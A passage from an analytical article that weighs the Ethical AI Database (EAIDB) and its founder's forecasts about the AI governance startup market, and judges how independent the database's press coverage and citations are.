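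Raghunathan called generative AI "incredibly powerful" in the same sentence as the comparison. He also wrote that its risks were already giving more businesses a reason to pay for safeguards, and that AI security was getting more attention from investors than any other category.

His forecast about acquisitions is harder to judge. In May 2023 he wrote that larger companies might soon buy the governance platforms, provided that the startups had a technical lead of about 36 months. He did not know whether they had one, and he set no date for the purchases. He had named Credo AI among the leading companies, and one of its investors, Mozilla Ventures (2026), still presented it as a portfolio company at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. That is evidence about only one company, so the forecast remains open. His prediction in the market study that demand for ethical AI would boom in the mid-to-late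 2020s also remains open, because that period has several years left to run.

### Who has noticed

EAIDB told Impact Entrepreneur that its reports had received over 3,000 reads. A read could be a download, a page visit or something else, and one person may account for several. Even if each read was a different person, this is a small audience for publications meant to inform investors and governments around the world, though a few hundred investors and officials could matter more than a large general audience. EAIDB also said it had "engaged with foreign government institutions". The article does not name them or describe the contact, which could have been anything from a formal consultation to an exchange of emails.

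Much of the other attention comes from companies with something to gain. UMNAI and Lumenova AI both announced their own listings and went straight on to describe their products. EAIDB checks whether a company belongs in the database but is not known to rank the ones that do, yet Lumenova presents its listing as a sign that it is a leader in AI governance. Lumenova also names five other "notable" startups: Abodoo, Abzu AI, Aeterna Labs, Akira AI and AlgoFace. These all begin with A and are in alphabetical order, so they may have been copied from the top of the list.

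Both companies also call EAIDB "the only publicly available, vetted database" of its kind, as does Impact Entrepreneur. Because the wording is identical, all three are probably repeating one claim from EAIDB's own publicity.

Enzai had less to gain from the podcast than a company listed in the database has from announcing its inclusion, but it sells governance software, and Raghunathan maps that market. The Montreal articles gave EAIDB a respectable platform, though he wrote them himself. Only a few notices came from people with no evident stake. A P2P Foundation wiki entry quotes EAIDB's description of itself, and Corliss mentioned the database to statisticians in Amstat News. Impact Entrepreneur gave it the most coverage of the three but relied on EAIDB for its information.

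None of these notices uses EAIDB's data for original research, such as checking how many of the listed companies survived. No academic paper or government document is known to cite the database either. Investors and compliance teams could still be using it, since people seldom cite the directory where they found a supplier.
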